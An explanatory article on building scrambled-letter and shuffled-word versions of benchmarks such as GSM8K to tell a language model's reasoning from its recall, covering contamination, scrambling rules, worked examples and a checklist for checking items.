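# Scrambled-text versions of reasoning benchmarks as a test of whether language models reason or recall

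## What a scrambled benchmark is and what it is meant to show

A scrambled benchmark is a published set of test questions whose letters or words have been put out of order. Researchers give a language model both the scrambled questions and the originals, then compare its scores. They often use the comparison as evidence of whether the model works out its answers or remembers them from training.

> Original: A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 of the rolls. How many rolls remain?
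>
> Letters scrambled: A kebar lsifl 6 yatsr htiw 12 lorsl cahe nda lsesl 50 fo hte sollr. oHw ynam lrosl nimear?
>
> Words shuffled: rolls 12 How the sells baker remain with 50 A each many of 6 rolls and trays rolls fills

The answer is 22 (6 × 12 − 50). A letter scramble rearranges the letters inside each word but keeps the words in order, so a patient reader can rebuild the question and then do the sum. A word shuffle keeps each word's spelling but changes the word order, so the text no longer shows what each number counts. The baker probably filled 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sold 50, but the same words also fit a baker who fills 50 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 6, leaving 594. Unscrambling means rebuilding the original text, whether in writing or inside the model; solving the problem is a separate, later step.

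### Why a public test gives an ambiguous score

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer requests. These models receive text as tokens, chunks of characters that are often whole common words, rather than as individual letters. "Rolls" may well be a single token, while its scrambled form "lorsl" will probably be split into a few fragments that seldom appeared together in the model's training text. Scrambling that looks mild to a human reader can therefore change most of the model's input.

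A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks are posted publicly on the web, often with their answers, and developers collect training text from the web in bulk. As a result, benchmark questions or answers can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A contaminated model can get a question right either by solving it or by having seen it before, and its score is the same in both cases.

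Models do store some test items. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) took a set of existing riddles, gave nine models the first 40% of each, and asked for the rest word for word. All nine completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost verbatim, and six completed the one about a thing with cities but no houses. The models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88), which the paper interprets as a sign of retrieval. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only nine models and a stronger model may simply be better at both tasks.

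Finding a question online does not prove that a given model has memorized it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes this point about MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, whose questions it found widely available on the web. Exposure also doesn't inflate every model's score equally. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. Some models, including ones from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 13% lower on the new problems, while the scores of GPT and Claude models hardly dropped.

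### Item recall, fact recall and reasoning

"Remembering the answer" can mean item recall or fact recall. Item recall is producing an answer because this question, or a near copy, was in the training data. Fact recall is using a learned fact to answer a question the model has not seen before. Reasoning is working out an answer from the information in the question, by steps that would also work if the details changed. If the baker puts 14 rolls on each tray, a model that reasons will answer 34, while a model relying on item recall may still answer 22.

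Whether recall is a fault depends on the task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which nobody could derive from the question without already knowing the term, so fact recall is the proper way to answer. The paper also quotes a commonsense quiz item that asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The link between "people" and the option "populated areas" is enough to answer it. A word problem calls for computation, since no stored fact gives the number of rolls the baker has left. A model that gets it right by item recall has not shown that it can do the computation.

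Nwadike and colleagues define these terms a little differently. They use "memorization" to mean near-exact retrieval of earlier text, which includes a stored definition as well as a stored test item. "Comprehension" covers learned associations that survive rewording. They reserve "reasoning" for a search in which each intermediate result affects the next step and when to stop. They also describe an awkward middle case. A model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may handle the next by something like muscle memory. This is not item recall, because the model has not seen that question, but it takes less reasoning than one would want the test to require.

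The benchmarks that researchers scramble, or might scramble, sit at different points on this range.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Where a right answer should come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems with several steps | Calculation from the question |
| AQuA-RAT | Algebra word problems with answer options | Calculation from the question |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge | Learned facts and associations |
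| BoolQ | Yes/no questions, each with a passage of text | The passage, though a learned fact will often do |
| RealtimeQA | Weekly quiz questions on recent news | A news text supplied with the question, if the events are too recent for training |
| AIME | Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students | Long calculation from the question |

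A model may be able to answer a scrambled CommonsenseQA item correctly from just two or three recognisable words and an ordinary fact, but it needs nearly every quantity in a scrambled GSM8K item, and the relations between them, to actually solve it.

### From an internet meme to a test suite

Jumbling letters became famous through a hoax. In September 2003, a paragraph spread online with the claim that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last stay in place. The paragraph was itself jumbled this way, and people found it easy to read. The effect is now called typoglycemia.

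Matt Davis, who worked on language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, looked for the study but found nobody in the city doing such research. The original was an unpublished 1976 doctoral thesis by Graham Rawlinson at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson found that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. One fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a whole page.

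The meme's rule is wrong as stated. Davis applied it to three sentences from the news, which get steadily harder to read. The last includes the phrase "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet" (the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient). The meme's own text is easy to read for reasons the rule doesn't include. In one of its sentences, 8 of the 15 words are intact. Words of two or three letters cannot change, many of the swaps are between neighbouring letters, and the reader can often guess what comes next. Scrambled Hebrew is harder to read (the correspondent who sent Davis a Hebrew version called it "a REAL mess"), perhaps because written Hebrew leaves out the vowels and so has less redundancy.

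People's ability to read scrambled words looks more modest in controlled experiments. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and Liversedge, 2006) reported that some sentences with transposed letters are fairly easy to read and others are not, and that the transpositions nearly always make reading at least a little harder. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (2019), Warrington, McGowan and colleagues measured this effect by tracking the eyes of 20 young and 20 older adults. They swapped two adjacent letters in every word of five letters or more. Readers answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly, and 31 of the 40 later marked none of the altered words as incomprehensible. But the swaps slowed their reading, most at the start of a word (*rpoblem*), less at the end (*problme*) and least in the middle (*porblem*). Swapping two adjacent letters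 changes a word far less than the full scramble in the baker problem, so these results give little idea of how people would do on a heavily scrambled benchmark.

In 2017, Sakaguchi and colleagues built a spelling corrector that ignores the order of a word's inner letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, asked why ignoring that order loses so little information. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only about 0.12% of distinct words become indistinguishable from another word when their inner letters lose their order, as "form" and "from" do. When all the letters may move, the share rises to about 1.27%. BERT, an older language model, used context to pick the right candidate about 97% of the time. However, it was given the rest of the sentence unscrambled, while a solver facing a fully scrambled question has no clean text to work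 from.

Shuffling whole words comes from a separate line of research. People find it harder to reject "the white was cat big" as ungrammatical than "the white was cat slowly", because swapping two words turns the first into a proper sentence. Mirault, Vandendaele and colleagues (2022), in *Transposed-word effects when reading serially*, studied this effect in readers who saw one word at a time. Shuffling words affected language models less than one would expect if they relied on grammar. In experiments from 2021 and 2022, models doing certain tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, were insensitive to shuffles that destroyed the syntax.

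Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) built on those experiments in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambling letters instead of words. They wanted to know whether models could read such text at all, since scrambling breaks up the tokens so thoroughly. Their suite, Scrambled Bench, tests whether a model can restore a scrambled sentence and whether it can answer a question from scrambled material. In one item, the model sees a news sentence that begins "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" and must answer an unscrambled question about which golfer won the tournament. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could do most of this.

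Cao and colleagues treated memorisation only as something to exclude, because their results would be unreliable if models had "simply memorized original content". They relied mainly on RealtimeQA questions from 17 March to 4 August 2023, which covered news that the models were unlikely to have learned. They dropped 73 of the 419 items from the question-answering task because the supplied text did not contain enough to answer the question, which left 346. To get these right, a model had to extract the answer from the scrambled sentence or guess among the options. The suite also included two older datasets without this safeguard, AQuA-RAT (2017) and DREAM (2019), the latter made up of multiple-choice questions about dialogues. *Word Form Matters* (2025) continued this line of research by looking inside models to see how they rebuild scrambled words.

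### How the tests came to stand for recall or reasoning

The intuition behind using scrambled text to distinguish reasoning from recall is that a model that reasons should still be able to answer a question if its meaning is recoverable, while a model that relies on memorized wording should do worse.

Much of the language used to explain what scrambled benchmarks are meant to show comes from related tests. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) says in almost the same words that, when mathematics questions are paraphrased, a reasoning model should still answer correctly, whereas "a memorization-based model may fail".

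In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) applied a related argument to scrambled benchmarks. They scrambled GSM8K, BoolQ and CommonsenseQA by letter, word and sentence, and found that some models did slightly better on scrambled yes/no questions than on the originals. They called such results "misleadingly optimistic" and took them to suggest that models are "still primarily data-driven", in contrast to human cognition. But "data-driven" covers all learned patterns, including recalled facts, so a model could be data-driven without having seen any of the test questions.

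Other researchers take a high score on damaged questions as evidence of recall. They argue that if the text no longer holds enough information to work out the answer, a correct answer must have come from somewhere else. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) make this case most plainly in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*. They damaged mathematics problems and programming tasks from the practice site LeetCode by adding typing errors, deleting words or cutting the text short. At the heaviest levels of damage, models still solved old LeetCode tasks in 122 of 900 attempts, but they solved none of the tasks published in March 2025, after the models' release. Sendyka and colleagues interpret this as "strong memorisation or overfitting to training data, rather than legitimate reasoning". *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports a similar test, in which the researchers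 removed the sentence that poses the question from mathematics problems. Some models remained highly accurate, and the paper suggests that near copies in the training data may let them succeed "through memory rather than reasoning". This is a weaker case, because a missing question is often easy to guess. If a problem says that a baker made 72 rolls and sold 50, the question is probably how many are left.

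Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, had already applied this logic to word order. They gave models questions that required combining two stated facts, shuffled the words within each fact, and expected any model that was reasoning over the facts to "do significantly worse", but accuracy barely changed. A steady score in this test is evidence against reasoning, the opposite of what it indicates in the paraphrase test. Mehrafarin and colleagues also raised the objection that a capable model might put the words back in order internally before answering.

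## How to scramble the letters of a question

A short program can scramble the letters of an entire benchmark in seconds, but researchers must first decide which words it should change, how far the letters may move and what it must leave alone. They have made these decisions differently, so two papers that both report results on "scrambled GSM8K" may have tested their models on very different texts.

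The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into words. Set numerals, punctuation and spaces aside so that they can go back in the same places.
2. List the words that the chosen rule can change. One-letter words never qualify.
3. Pick words at random until they make up the scramble rate, which is the share of words to alter.
4. Put the movable letters of each picked word in random order. If this happens to give back the original word, draw again.
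5. Join everything back together.
6. Save the scrambled text, the rule, the rate and the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices, so that someone else can repeat them).

The redraw in step 4 matters because short words have few possible orders. "Of" has only two, so a single draw leaves it unchanged half the time. In the fully scrambled examples that Cao and colleagues print, every two-letter word comes out reversed ("ot", "fo", "ta"), so their program probably rejected unchanged words. A program that redraws also needs a way to stop when a word has no other order. If the first and last letters of "week" must stay in place, only the two e's can move, so every draw gives "week" again and the program will redraw forever.

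Words that stay the same when scrambled or reversed can also distort an analysis. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, checked its word-unscrambling and word-reversal tasks for contamination. The suspicious items were mostly palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak". Removing them left a harder set, so the model's score fell, which could have been mistaken for a sign of contamination.

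### Four rules applied to one sentence

Cao and colleagues scrambled words using three rules. RS (randomly scramble) lets every letter in a word move, KF (keep first) keeps the first letter in place, and KFL (keep first and last) keeps both the first and last letters in place, as in the internet meme. A fourth method, full reversal, writes each word backwards. The table shows all four methods applied to the first sentence of the baker problem, which has 12 words and 3 numerals.

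| Rule | Result | Words it can change | Average changed without redraws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 of the rolls. | – | – |
| RS | A kebar lsifl 6 yatsr htiw 12 lorsl cahe nda lsesl 50 fo hte sollr. | 11 | 10.0 |
| KF | A brkea flsil 6 tsyra whti 12 rlslo ehca adn slsel 50 of teh rsoll. | 10 | 8.3 |
| KFL | A bkaer flils 6 tyras wtih 12 rlols ecah and slels 50 of the rllos. | 8 | 5.3 |
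| Reversal | A rekab sllif 6 syart htiw 12 sllor hcae dna slles 50 fo eht sllor. | 11 | 11 |

A scramble rate of 100% therefore means something different under each rule. KFL cannot change words of three letters or fewer, which Sperduti and Moreo found make up about 44% of the words in the British National Corpus. A text "100% scrambled" under KFL still has nearly half its words intact, including most of its function words. KFL also allows fewer scrambled forms of the words it does change. For example, "baker" has 119 possible scrambled forms under RS, 23 under KF and 5 under KFL.

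If a model does worse under RS than under KFL, the cause could be that the outer letters moved or that RS scrambles more words. To separate these causes, Cao and colleagues added three rules. Like KFL, each scrambles only words of more than three letters and keeps two letters of each word in place. KR2 keeps two letters at random positions, KL&KR1 keeps the last letter and one random letter, and KF&KR1 keeps the first letter and one random letter. Any difference in scores among these rules and KFL therefore comes from which letters were kept in place.

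Yu and colleagues used a wider set of operations, which also add and remove letters. Applied to the word "remain", they look like this:

| Operation | What it does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder all | Moves any letter | nimear |
| Reorder internal | Moves letters between the first and last | riaemn |
| Reorder beginning | Moves the first letter | ermain |
| Reorder end | Moves the last letter | remani |
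| Reverse | Writes the word backwards | niamer |
| Insert | Adds a letter at the beginning, at the end or inside | kremain, remaink, remkain |
| Delete | Drops a letter at the beginning, at the end or inside | emain, remai, reman |

Unlike the other methods, deletion removes information. Without its first letter, "sells" becomes "ells", which could also come from "bells", "tells" or "yells", so a reader can identify the original word only from context.

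Yu and colleagues' "reorder all" differs from RS in the arithmetic example they print, where words of three letters or fewer stay intact ("iamrSa is the nassatsti oachc of a rccseo aetm"). That version would change 8 words in the baker sentence, as many as KFL. Their printed example of reversal also changes short words, turning "the" into "eht". If their programs worked this way throughout, reversal changed more words than reordering did, so a comparison of the two mixes that effect with the effect of letter order. They also use "scrambling ratio" to mean the number of operations inside each word, from one to four, whereas the rates of 20%, 50% and 100% in Cao and colleagues' tests are the share of words scrambled.

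Sperduti and Moreo avoided randomness by sorting letters alphabetically. "Baker" becomes "baekr" if the outer letters stay in place and "abekr" if every letter is sorted. Sorting gives a word the same form wherever it occurs, while random scrambling can give it different forms. The RS version above turns "rolls" first into "lorsl" and then into "sollr", so a solver has to realise that the baker is selling the same things that went on the trays.

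### What to leave intact

Researchers usually don't scramble numerals. Cao and colleagues exempted them, and the word problems that Yu and colleagues print keep their digits and dollar signs. Unlike a scrambled word, a scrambled number doesn't look wrong, so a reader couldn't tell from the text that it had changed. If "12" became "21", the answer to the baker problem would change from 22 to 76.

Number words get scrambled too, unless the program has a list of them to leave alone. In one problem from Yu and colleagues, a coach has "four dozen" bottles of water, which the scramble turns into "rfuo zneod". GPT-4o began its calculation with 4 bottles instead of 48. Scrambling number words is reasonable because a reader can restore them, but it makes a problem that spells out its quantities harder than one that uses digits. The program should treat number words the same way in every item, and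 researchers should report whether it scrambles them.

Units pose a similar problem. Cao and colleagues scrambled them along with everything else, so "km/hr" became "mk/rh", which is easy to guess. But "mg" would become "gm", an old abbreviation for gram, making the quantity a thousand times larger. Formulas in their algebra problems, such as "8a + 5b = 22", stayed intact only because each variable was a single letter, which RS cannot rearrange. It would turn "sin" into "nis" or "isn", so it is safer to exclude formulas from scrambling than to rely on their variables being short.

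The next decision is which part of the item to scramble. For their news questions, Cao and colleagues scrambled only the supporting text and left the question and answer options clean. In one item, the text begins "A reGebr byba ulfaorm wsa titbudiserd", the question asks which product reached some US stores despite a recall, and the options are salad dressing, baby formula, ground beef and whole milk. A solver can get this right by noticing that "byba ulfaorm" has the same letters as "Baby formula", without reading the rest of the sentence. Clean options make the scrambled text easier to decode, but scrambled options can be harder to restore because an option is often a single word with no context.

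Yu and colleagues also mixed clean and scrambled parts. In their printed BoolQ items, the passage is scrambled but the yes/no question is clean, so a model that knows the relevant fact can answer without the passage. Their CommonsenseQA items have a scrambled question and clean options. This makes score drops on the two benchmarks hard to compare.

Some prompts also include worked examples, which are solved problems placed before the real one. Cao and colleagues put four before each algebra problem and varied the scramble rate in the examples separately from the rate in the problem. They left the example solutions unscrambled, and these solutions repeat much of the questions' wording. One scrambled question contains "fI 10 si edadd ot ceha umenbr", and its solution starts "If 10 is added to each number". An example like this teaches the model how to read the scrambled text as well as how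 to solve the problem.

Capitals and punctuation also carry clues. In both teams' examples, a capital letter moves with its letter, so "Sunday" becomes "duySan" and the capital S shows which letter came first. For names and the first words of sentences, RS therefore reveals the letter that KF would have kept. Lowercasing the whole text removes this clue but also hides which words are names. Acronyms are the worst case, because the scrambled version can look just as plausible as the original. Cao and colleagues' program, for example, turned "FDA" into "ADF", with no sign that the letters had been moved.

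Their program kept commas and full stops in place and scrambled each part of a hyphenated word separately, so "yo-yos" became "oy-soy". "I'm" did not change because it has only one letter on each side of the apostrophe.

### Words with more than one reading

A scrambled word is ambiguous if its letters spell more than one word, which is common even in simple text. "Kebar" could be "baker", "brake" or "break", and "yatsr" could be "trays" or "stray". The last word of the baker problem, "nimear", could be "remain" or "marine". Keeping the first and last letters in place rules out all of these alternatives.

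A scrambled word without context may have more than one answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes a task in which a model must turn scrambled letters into an English word, with "ormf" as the sample item. The criteria in the task description are whether the response uses the right letters and whether it is a real word, so "form" and "from" both pass.

Sperduti and Moreo call this merging of distinct words "collapse". In the British National Corpus, 1,372 distinct words collapse when only the inner letters are scrambled, and 13,904 when all the letters are. These are few of the corpus's distinct words, but they include some of the most common words in English, such as "with" (which collapses with "whit"), "how" (with "who") and "there" (with "three"). Multiplying the number of collapsing words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences for scrambling the inner letters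 and 36 million for scrambling all of them. The corpus has about 100 million words, so a reader would meet an ambiguous form roughly once in 40 words with the inner letters scrambled and once in three with all the letters scrambled.

Context settles most of these cases. BERT picked "with" over "whit" 99.9% of the time, for example. Its average accuracy was high, but it did poorly on some words, mostly rare words and names. It was right only 39% of the time when the word was "spectre" rather than "sceptre", 48% for "enquire" rather than "Enrique", and 31% for "premiss" rather than "impress". Sometimes the sentence allows both words. In "could you give me your number there?", BERT preferred "three", and a person might well do the same.

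Ambiguity spoils an item only if the different readings lead to different answers. The coach in the water-bottle problem is called Samira, which has the same letters as Marisa, but her name doesn't affect how many bottles are left. In a problem that says Amy has three more rolls than May, scrambling the names in lower case would make it impossible to tell who has more.

Sperduti and Moreo also tested how much usable information remains when text is scrambled throughout a model's training. They trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia, one on clean text, one on words with their inner letters sorted, and one on words with all their letters sorted. Words of fewer than four letters stayed intact in every version. They then fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of English-understanding tasks, and averaged its scores.

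| Training text | GLUE average after 500,000 steps | After 2 million steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.712 | – |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With more training, the model trained on sorted inner letters almost caught up with the clean model, while the fully sorted model stopped improving. The clean model had no extra training, however, so the comparison favors the model with sorted inner letters. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting the inner letters keeps most of the information and sorting all of them loses some. This is plausible given the collapse counts, but the final gap between the two sorted models is only 0.015, and the fully sorted model was ahead at 500,000 steps. Scrambling did the most harm on a task that involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical. After 500,000 steps, the scores on that task were 0.195 for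 the clean model, 0.106 with inner letters sorted and 0.072 with all letters sorted.

These models learned the sorted forms as ordinary vocabulary. For one of them, "pelope" (people) was a single token. A scrambled benchmark usually tests a model trained mostly on normal text. The GLUE scores therefore show that the sorted forms retain the information, but not whether such a model can use it.

### Transformations that a script can undo

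No program can restore a randomly scrambled question from the scrambled text alone, which makes the test harder to check. The builder can save each letter's new position and use that record to reverse the scramble, but this only confirms that the scrambling program worked correctly, not that a solver without the record could recover the question.

A stricter design uses only deterministic transformations that a fixed rule can undo exactly, so anagrams are no longer a problem. The simplest is to write each word backwards, since "rekab" read backwards can only be "baker". A rail fence cipher also moves letters out of their own words, by writing the text in a zigzag across two or more rows and then reading off each row. With two rows, "baker fills" becomes "bkrfls" followed by "ae il". The builder runs a second script to undo the transformation on every item and rejects any that don't match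 the original character for character.

If the scrambling follows a fixed rule, the prompt can also state the rule, for example that the letters of every word are reversed, and ask the model to restore the question before solving it. Cao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues mentioned the scrambling when they asked models to restore a text, but the question-answering prompts they print present the scrambled text without comment. A model that fails on such a prompt may not have worked out how the words were scrambled. Stating the rule removes that explanation but also makes the test partly one of following instructions.

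The text needs cleaning before it is scrambled. Mathematics benchmarks often contain LaTeX, a typesetting notation in which commands start with a backslash: `\le` stands for ≤ and `\frac{3}{4}` for three quarters. Reversing or scrambling a command destroys it, so the builder should first convert it to plain symbols or else leave the whole formula unscrambled. LaTeX also marks the start and end of a formula with dollar signs. A script that looks for these will work on contest problems but fail on problems with prices. In `$20 per lawn and $15 per dog`, it will treat the text between the two dollar signs as a formula and leave it unscrambled. Accented letters can also cause trouble, because some files store the accent as a separate character, and reversal then attaches it to the wrong letter.

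Backslashes can also make characters disappear. Suppose a problem includes the condition n ≤ 12, written in LaTeX as `n\le 12`. Reversing the letters of the first word and keeping the numeral gives `el\n 12`, which still has all seven characters. But in many programming languages, a backslash followed by n is an escape sequence, a code for a line break. Python's *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of that language's reference manual, explains that Python decodes such sequences in ordinary strings and leaves them alone in raw strings, which have an r before the opening quotation mark. Pasting the reversed text into a program therefore gives two different results:

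```python
len(r"el\n 12")   # 7 characters
len("el\n 12")    # 6 characters: backslash and n are now one line break
```

In the second version the variable n is missing, so the model receives a condition without its variable, and Python gives no warning. Raw strings only partly solve the problem, because a reversed command such as `carf\` ends in a backslash, and a raw string can't end in a single one. It is simpler to keep the questions in a data file and have the program read them.

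The reversal script can miss the same error. If someone pastes `\frac` into a program as an ordinary string, Python turns the `\f` into a page-break character before any reversal. The script will then restore the damaged string and report a match. It should compare its output with the source file instead of the copy inside the program.

### A checklist for each item

Researchers should run these checks before testing any model, since rejecting items after looking at its answers can bias the result. If a scrambled question fails, its original should also be removed so that both scores cover the same questions.

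- **Letters:** For a reordering rule, every scrambled word has exactly the letters of the original word. Reject the item if any have gone missing.
- **Amount of change:** The number of words that actually changed matches the intended rate. Redraw if too many came back intact.
- **Protected text:** Numerals, signs, formulas and option labels are identical to those in the source file.
- **Reversal:** The reversal script, or the saved record of letter positions, restores the source text exactly.
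- **Other readings:** A search of a word list that includes names finds no second reading that would change the answer. If it does, leave that word unscrambled or reject the item.
- **Clean clues:** The unscrambled parts don't give the answer away by themselves. An item in which only one option shares its letters with the passage needs at least a flag.
- **Human check:** Someone who hasn't seen the original can restore enough of the text to answer. For heavy scrambles this may be slow, and a sample of items will have to do.
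- **Answer key:** The stored answer belongs to this question and is among the options. In one example printed by Yu and colleagues, the question is about a man watching actors from above a stage, the model's response is about a doctor, and the listed answer, "catwalk", isn't one of the five options. Elsewhere in the same appendix, the answer to that question is "theatre".

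## How to shuffle words and sentences, and when the answer is lost

Anyone who shuffles the words of a question has to check, item by item, whether the result still leads to a single answer, because some of the links between the words may be impossible to rebuild. The following problem shows how this can happen:

> Oliver gathers 44 kiwis on Friday. Then he gathers 58 kiwis on Saturday. On Sunday, he gathers twice the number of kiwis he gathered on Friday. How many kiwis does Oliver have?

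The Sunday harvest is 88 kiwis, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

### Six ways to reorder a text

The table shows six operations, each applied to the first two sentences. The last column lists the answers that still make sense when the same operation is applied to the whole problem.

| Operation | Result | Possible answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle all words | kiwis Saturday. he on gathers 44 Then Oliver Friday. 58 gathers on kiwis | 190 or 218 |
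| Shuffle within each sentence | kiwis Friday 44 Oliver on gathers. Saturday gathers on 58 he kiwis Then. | 190 |
| Shuffle two-word groups | kiwis on Then he 44 kiwis gathers 58 on Friday. Oliver gathers Saturday. | 190 |
| Swap neighbouring words | gathers Oliver kiwis 44 Friday on. he Then 58 gathers on kiwis Saturday. | 190 |
| Reverse the word order | Friday on kiwis 44 gathers Oliver. Saturday on kiwis 58 gathers he Then. | 190 |
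| Reorder sentences | Then he gathers 58 kiwis on Saturday. Oliver gathers 44 kiwis on Friday. | 190 |

Reversing the word order and swapping each pair of neighbouring words both follow a fixed rule, so a script can undo them exactly. A program can also swap neighbouring words at random. The number of swaps controls how much the order differs from the original, and enough swaps produce a full shuffle.

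Researchers have used different rules for a "random" shuffle. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) reshuffled a sentence only if it came out unchanged, so some words could stay where they were. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) moved every word to a new position.

Methods that shuffle groups of words also differ in how they form the groups. Pham and colleagues cut each sentence into consecutive groups of one, two or three words, then shuffled the groups. With groups of three, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?" In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) took groups from random positions in the sentence and left the remaining words as single units. With groups of four, a six-word sentence becomes one group and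 two single words.

Even shuffling words in groups of two can leave the answer recoverable. In the kiwi problem, "44 kiwis" can only be followed by "on Friday". The group "gathers 58" must be followed by "kiwis on", and then by a group that starts with a day. The only such groups are "Saturday. On" and "Sunday, he", so 58 cannot be Friday's number. This deduction requires knowing where the groups begin and end, so the prompt should state the group size.

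### The kiwi problem with every word shuffled

Here is the whole problem after a full shuffle, with each punctuation mark still attached to its word:

> kiwis on the Saturday. he gathers does 58 many Friday. Oliver of on have? twice kiwis he Then gathers number How kiwis Sunday, on he 44 gathered Oliver gathers On Friday. kiwis

A patient solver can rebuild most of the scrambled problem. "How", "many" and "have?" belong to the question. "Sunday," has a comma, so it probably opened a sentence. Friday is the only day that appears twice, which suggests that Oliver doubles Friday's number. But the solver can't tell whether he picked 44 or 58 kiwis on Friday.

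If a is Friday's number and b is Saturday's, the total is a + b + 2a, or 3a + b. The total is 190 if Friday's number is 44 and Saturday's is 58, and 218 if the two are swapped. A solver that recovers everything else has to guess which number is Friday's and will be right about half the time, while one that recalls the item will answer 190 every time.

Punctuation matters because, if the program strips it, the same 32 words also make this problem, whose answer is 102: "Oliver gathers 44 kiwis. Then he gathers 58 kiwis on Friday. On Sunday he gathers twice the number of kiwis he gathered on Friday. How many kiwis does Oliver have on Saturday?"

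Shuffling the words within each sentence keeps 44 with Friday and 58 with Saturday, so it normally preserves the answer. But without the comma after "Sunday", the third sentence could also mean that Oliver picked twice as many on Friday as on Sunday. He would then have picked 22 on Sunday, for a total of 124.

Shuffling words only within sentences still loses the answer to the baker problem, because all three of its numbers are in one sentence. Whether the answer can be recovered therefore depends on the item as well as the operation.

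### Counting the answers before using an item

A scramble is recoverable if a solver can still determine the original question, or at least its answer, from the scrambled text. It is unrecoverable if the scramble has destroyed information that the answer depends on. To tell which kind an item is, the builder can count the answers that fit the shuffled text:

1. Write the solution as a formula, and mark the numbers, names and days that could trade places.
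2. List the sensible problems that use exactly the same words and respect whatever the shuffle preserved, such as sentence boundaries or word groups.
3. Solve each one and count the different answers. If there is more than one, the item is unrecoverable.

Different arrangements of the numbers can give the same answer. In the baker problem, there are six ways to assign the three numbers, but swapping the number of trays with the number of rolls per tray doesn't change the product, so there are only three possible answers: 22, 288 and 594. A solver that picks an arrangement at random will be right a third of the time. If Oliver had picked no kiwis on Sunday, swapping 44 and 58 would still give a total of 102.

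Chance is only a rough guide to how well a solver can do without recalling the item, because some arrangements are more plausible than others. A small bakery is more likely to fill 6 trays than 50. Answer options can also make a lost answer recoverable. If the kiwi problem offered 190 as an option but not 218, a solver could rule out the wrong arrangement without knowing which number was Friday's.

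Given the formula for each solution, a script can try every order of the numbers (120 for five numbers) and flag the items whose answer changes. It will miss alternatives that depend on wording, such as the question about Saturday, so someone still has to read the items it doesn't flag.

### How much of a sentence its words give away

Before chat models, researchers mostly shuffled words to find out whether language models used grammar. Pham and colleagues tested classifiers built on BERT and two related models, using six yes/no tasks from GLUE. They kept only items that a classifier had answered correctly, balanced them so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five tasks, 75% to 90% of answers stayed correct. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%.

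Many of these items contained words that revealed the answer. In film reviews, a single word such as "thrilling" was enough to predict the verdict for at least 60% of the items. In tasks that ask whether two texts match, the classifiers relied on words the texts had in common. Even swapping two nouns, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", left most answers unchanged. A high score after shuffling may therefore mean only that the task doesn't require word order.

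*UnNatural Language Inference* tested models on pairs of sentences, which they had to label by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha and colleagues made 100 shuffled versions of each pair. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly, and for 98.7% of the pairs it gave the right label to at least one shuffled version. A model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so the second figure means little. A better measure is the share of shuffled versions RoBERTa labelled correctly when it had got the original pair right, which was about 71%.

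Two human experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and scored 58% and 38%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. This comparison favors the model because Sinha and colleagues chose only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. They also trained RoBERTa to be unsure about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs for which it labelled at least one shuffled version correctly then fell to about 33%, while its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%.

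These models had all been trained on normal text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words within every sentence. They then fine-tuned it on tasks with normal word order. It scored only 3.3 points lower on average than a model with normal training. A model trained on words drawn at random, rather than on shuffled real sentences, scored 18 points lower. Information about which words occur together seemed to be enough for most of these tasks.

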